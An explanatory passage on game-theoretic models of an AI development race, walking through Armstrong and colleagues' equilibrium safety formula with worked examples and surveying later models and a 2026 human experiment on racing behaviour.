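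Every team values the possible results in the same way:

| Result | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its system is safe. | 1 |
| Another team wins and its system is safe. | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's system causes a disaster. | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

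Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the teams have the same level of safety and one of them lowers it slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. On the other hand, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

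*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, then with two teams *s* is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With three, *s* falls to 2/3, and the risk rises to 1/3. The third team raises the risk even though it is no more reckless than the others, because it reduces each team's chance of winning from a half to a third. Each team then has less to lose by making its own system more dangerous.

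Each of the three teams chooses a one-third chance of disaster. Only the winner's system gets built, so the total risk is also one third, rather than the sum of the teams' risks.

The model also shows why changing one actor may not remove a structural risk. If one of the three teams returned to complete safety while the others stayed at 2/3, it would win only about 19 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.22 to 0.19, and the risk of disaster would fall from 33 to 27 per cent. If all three returned to complete safety, there would be no risk and each team's expected payoff would be 0.33, but no team can bring this about alone.

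### What teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more. For the same values of *µ* and *e*, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

In this case, the danger grows as the teams know more. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how safe it can be. If *e* is 1 and the leading team is ahead by 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, because any more would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake it.

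Adding a third team can lower the risk, despite the general rule that more competitors mean more danger. If *µ* is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model translates, in Singer's sense, claims about single teams into a claim about the whole race. Like Putnam's two-level games, it takes the players' aims as given, although a long race might well increase the enmity between teams.

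Nobody knows how to measure *µ* or *e* for real AI companies, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also treats each team as a single rational actor that chooses its own level of safety, but Uber's managers did not choose to have an operator who watched television. A fuller translation would have to begin with the people inside each company, as Allison did with the American government, and derive the company's level of safety from what they do.

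Armstrong and colleagues used the model to suggest building trust between teams, encouraging teams to merge, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Trust can have a large effect. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, halving the enmity *e* to 0.5 restores complete safety among the three teams.

### Later models of the race

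*To regulate or not* (2019) keeps the idea of a race but extends it over many rounds. Teams that follow safety procedures have higher costs and move more slowly than teams that ignore them. A disaster harms only the team that ignored the procedures, whereas in the earlier model a careful team could lose everything through a rival's disaster. Both models are about "risk" in an AI race, but the earlier one concerns a loss to all teams and the 2019 one a loss to a single team, so averaging their results would be a mistake.

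*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies the same kind of race, but each team's place in a network determines which teams it competes with. The total number of competitors therefore does not fully describe the race, because a newcomer that competes with one team may have a different effect from one that competes with all of them.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by companies to share extremely large profits to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. This promise should make losing less bad, much as lower enmity does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from investment theory, under which a company should usually delay a costly and irreversible project that might fail. That theory assumes the company can lose no more than it invested, but the paper's model adds a possible catastrophe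 with far greater losses.

Many arguments for racing are based on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes these payoffs, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If each country would rather both held back than win a dangerous race, it does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. Total risk is still calculated from the countries' individual choices, but under these preferences they may choose not to race.

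Experiments can test what such models assume about individual behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on how they had begun, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind. A model in which each team sets its level of safety only once leaves out these reactions. The participants decided for themselves, so the experiment does not show how an AI company's choice may result from an argument between engineers who want more tests and managers who want an earlier launch.
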